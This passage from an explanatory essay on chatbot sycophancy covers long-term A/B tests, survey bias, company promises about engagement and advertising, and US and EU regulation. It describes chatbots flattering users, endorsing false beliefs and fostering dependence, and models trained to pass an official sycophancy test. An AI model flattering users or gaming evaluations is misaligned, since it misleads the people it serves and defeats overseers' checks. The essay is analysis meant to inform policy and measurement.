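Waiting longer helps when users can discover the harm themselves and respond to it. Google found this with advertisements. In *Focusing on the Long-term* (2015), Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang showed groups of search users ads that differed in number or quality for an extended period, then showed all the groups the same ads. Any remaining difference in clicks had to come from what people had learned.

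People who had seen more or worse ads became less likely to click on any ad. An ordinary A/B test would have counted the extra clicks at the start but missed this later loss. Google used the results to halve the number of ads in mobile search.

The same design could show how a chatbot changes its users. A company could give one group an agreeable version and another a more critical one for three months, then move both groups to the same version. If the first group kept asking for more reassurance than the second, the agreeable version had probably changed their habits.

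Measuring return visits is a poor way to correct for flattery, because users often don't notice it and tend to prefer a chatbot that agrees with them. A longer test could give this preference more time to raise the return rate. Selecting for return visits can also favor chatbots that make users dependent, since someone who no longer makes decisions without the chatbot comes back every day.

Later surveys can separate these cases if they ask about results. For example, a month after a user argues with a friend, a company could ask whether the two have made up. The wording matters too. In Hall and Hart's experiment, a survey about learning would have favoured the challenging chatbot, while one about enjoyment would have favoured the validating chatbot.

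Surveys also miss people who have left. Suppose 90 of 100 users rate a chatbot 8 out of 10 and the other ten rate it 2, for an average of 7.4. If the ten unhappy users leave before the next survey, the average rises to 8 even though the chatbot hasn't improved. A company therefore has to survey everyone it assigned to each version, including those who stopped using the chatbot.

### Promises about time spent

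OpenAI has repeatedly said it doesn't try to maximize the time people spend in ChatGPT. In 2025, The Decoder's *OpenAI says it doesn't want ChatGPT to become a social media time sink* reported that the company preferred to judge ChatGPT by whether people came back and felt they were making progress. OpenAI also announced reminders to take a break during long sessions, and said ChatGPT would help users think through questions such as whether to end a relationship, rather than answer them directly.

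In January 2026, OpenAI announced plans to test advertising in ChatGPT. It repeated that it did not optimize for time spent and said it put user trust ahead of revenue. The following month, Anthropic said Claude would stay free of ads, partly because advertising would create an incentive to increase how long and how often people used it.

A company can keep a promise about time spent and still select for other forms of engagement, such as daily use. Increasing daily use was a goal in OpenAI's October 2025 memo. If the product shows ads, each additional visit can also bring in revenue directly. To check the promise, outsiders would need to know which metrics decide the company's A/B tests.

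### What do governments require?

In December 2025, dozens of US state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other AI companies about sycophantic and delusional output. They asked for safety tests before release and for independent auditors who could publish their findings without the company's approval. These demands address the lack of verification that Georgetown Law had described. The letter is not legally binding, but attorneys general can sue companies under existing consumer protection laws.

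California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, is binding but narrower. It covers companion chatbots, which are designed to meet users' social needs. Operators must have a procedure for dealing with suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, they must also remind users they know to be minors that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue. An earlier draft also restricted unpredictable rewards that encourage more use, but legislators removed this restriction. The law as passed does not require a test for sycophancy or restrict which metrics a company uses to choose a model.

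The European Union's planned Digital Fairness Act could apply to engagement metrics more directly, because the European Commission intends it to address addictive design and manipulative interfaces. The Commission scheduled its proposal for the end of 2026. The European Parliament and member states would then have to agree on a text before the act could bind anyone.

### Cost, choice and enforcement

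A company loses more by giving up a harmful winner than by running the checks that catch it. For a service with a billion users, a rise in the return rate from 50 to 50.3 percent means three million more people coming back. Companies can also object that more checks make releases slower and more expensive, but the tests are fairly cheap, since a few thousand messages are a tiny fraction of a chatbot's daily traffic. A long-term comparison group needs no new users. With more than a billion people using ChatGPT each week, a group of 1 percent would contain over 10 million.

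Another objection is that adults should be free to choose a flattering chatbot, and some clearly want one. OpenAI planned to retire GPT-4o in August 2025 but kept it for paying users after protests. Silberling (2026), in *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model*, reports that GPT-4o was still OpenAI's highest scorer for sycophancy when the company withdrew it in February 2026. By then it was the focus of several lawsuits over self-harm and delusions.

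A release rule doesn't have to forbid warmth, because Cheng and colleagues traced the effects on users to agreement rather than tone. A company could let users choose a friendly or blunt style and still block versions that endorse false beliefs or harmful plans. This would not settle every case, because people can reasonably disagree about who was right in a quarrel.

That uncertainty also makes sycophancy difficult to regulate. A law with a fixed maximum score would need an official test, and companies could train their models to pass it. Regulators could more easily enforce a rule requiring each company to publish its results on a common set of messages, the limit it had set in advance, and any release that exceeded that limit. Georgetown Law points to two public sets of sycophancy questions that could be a starting point, though auditors would also need private questions that no company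 had used in training.
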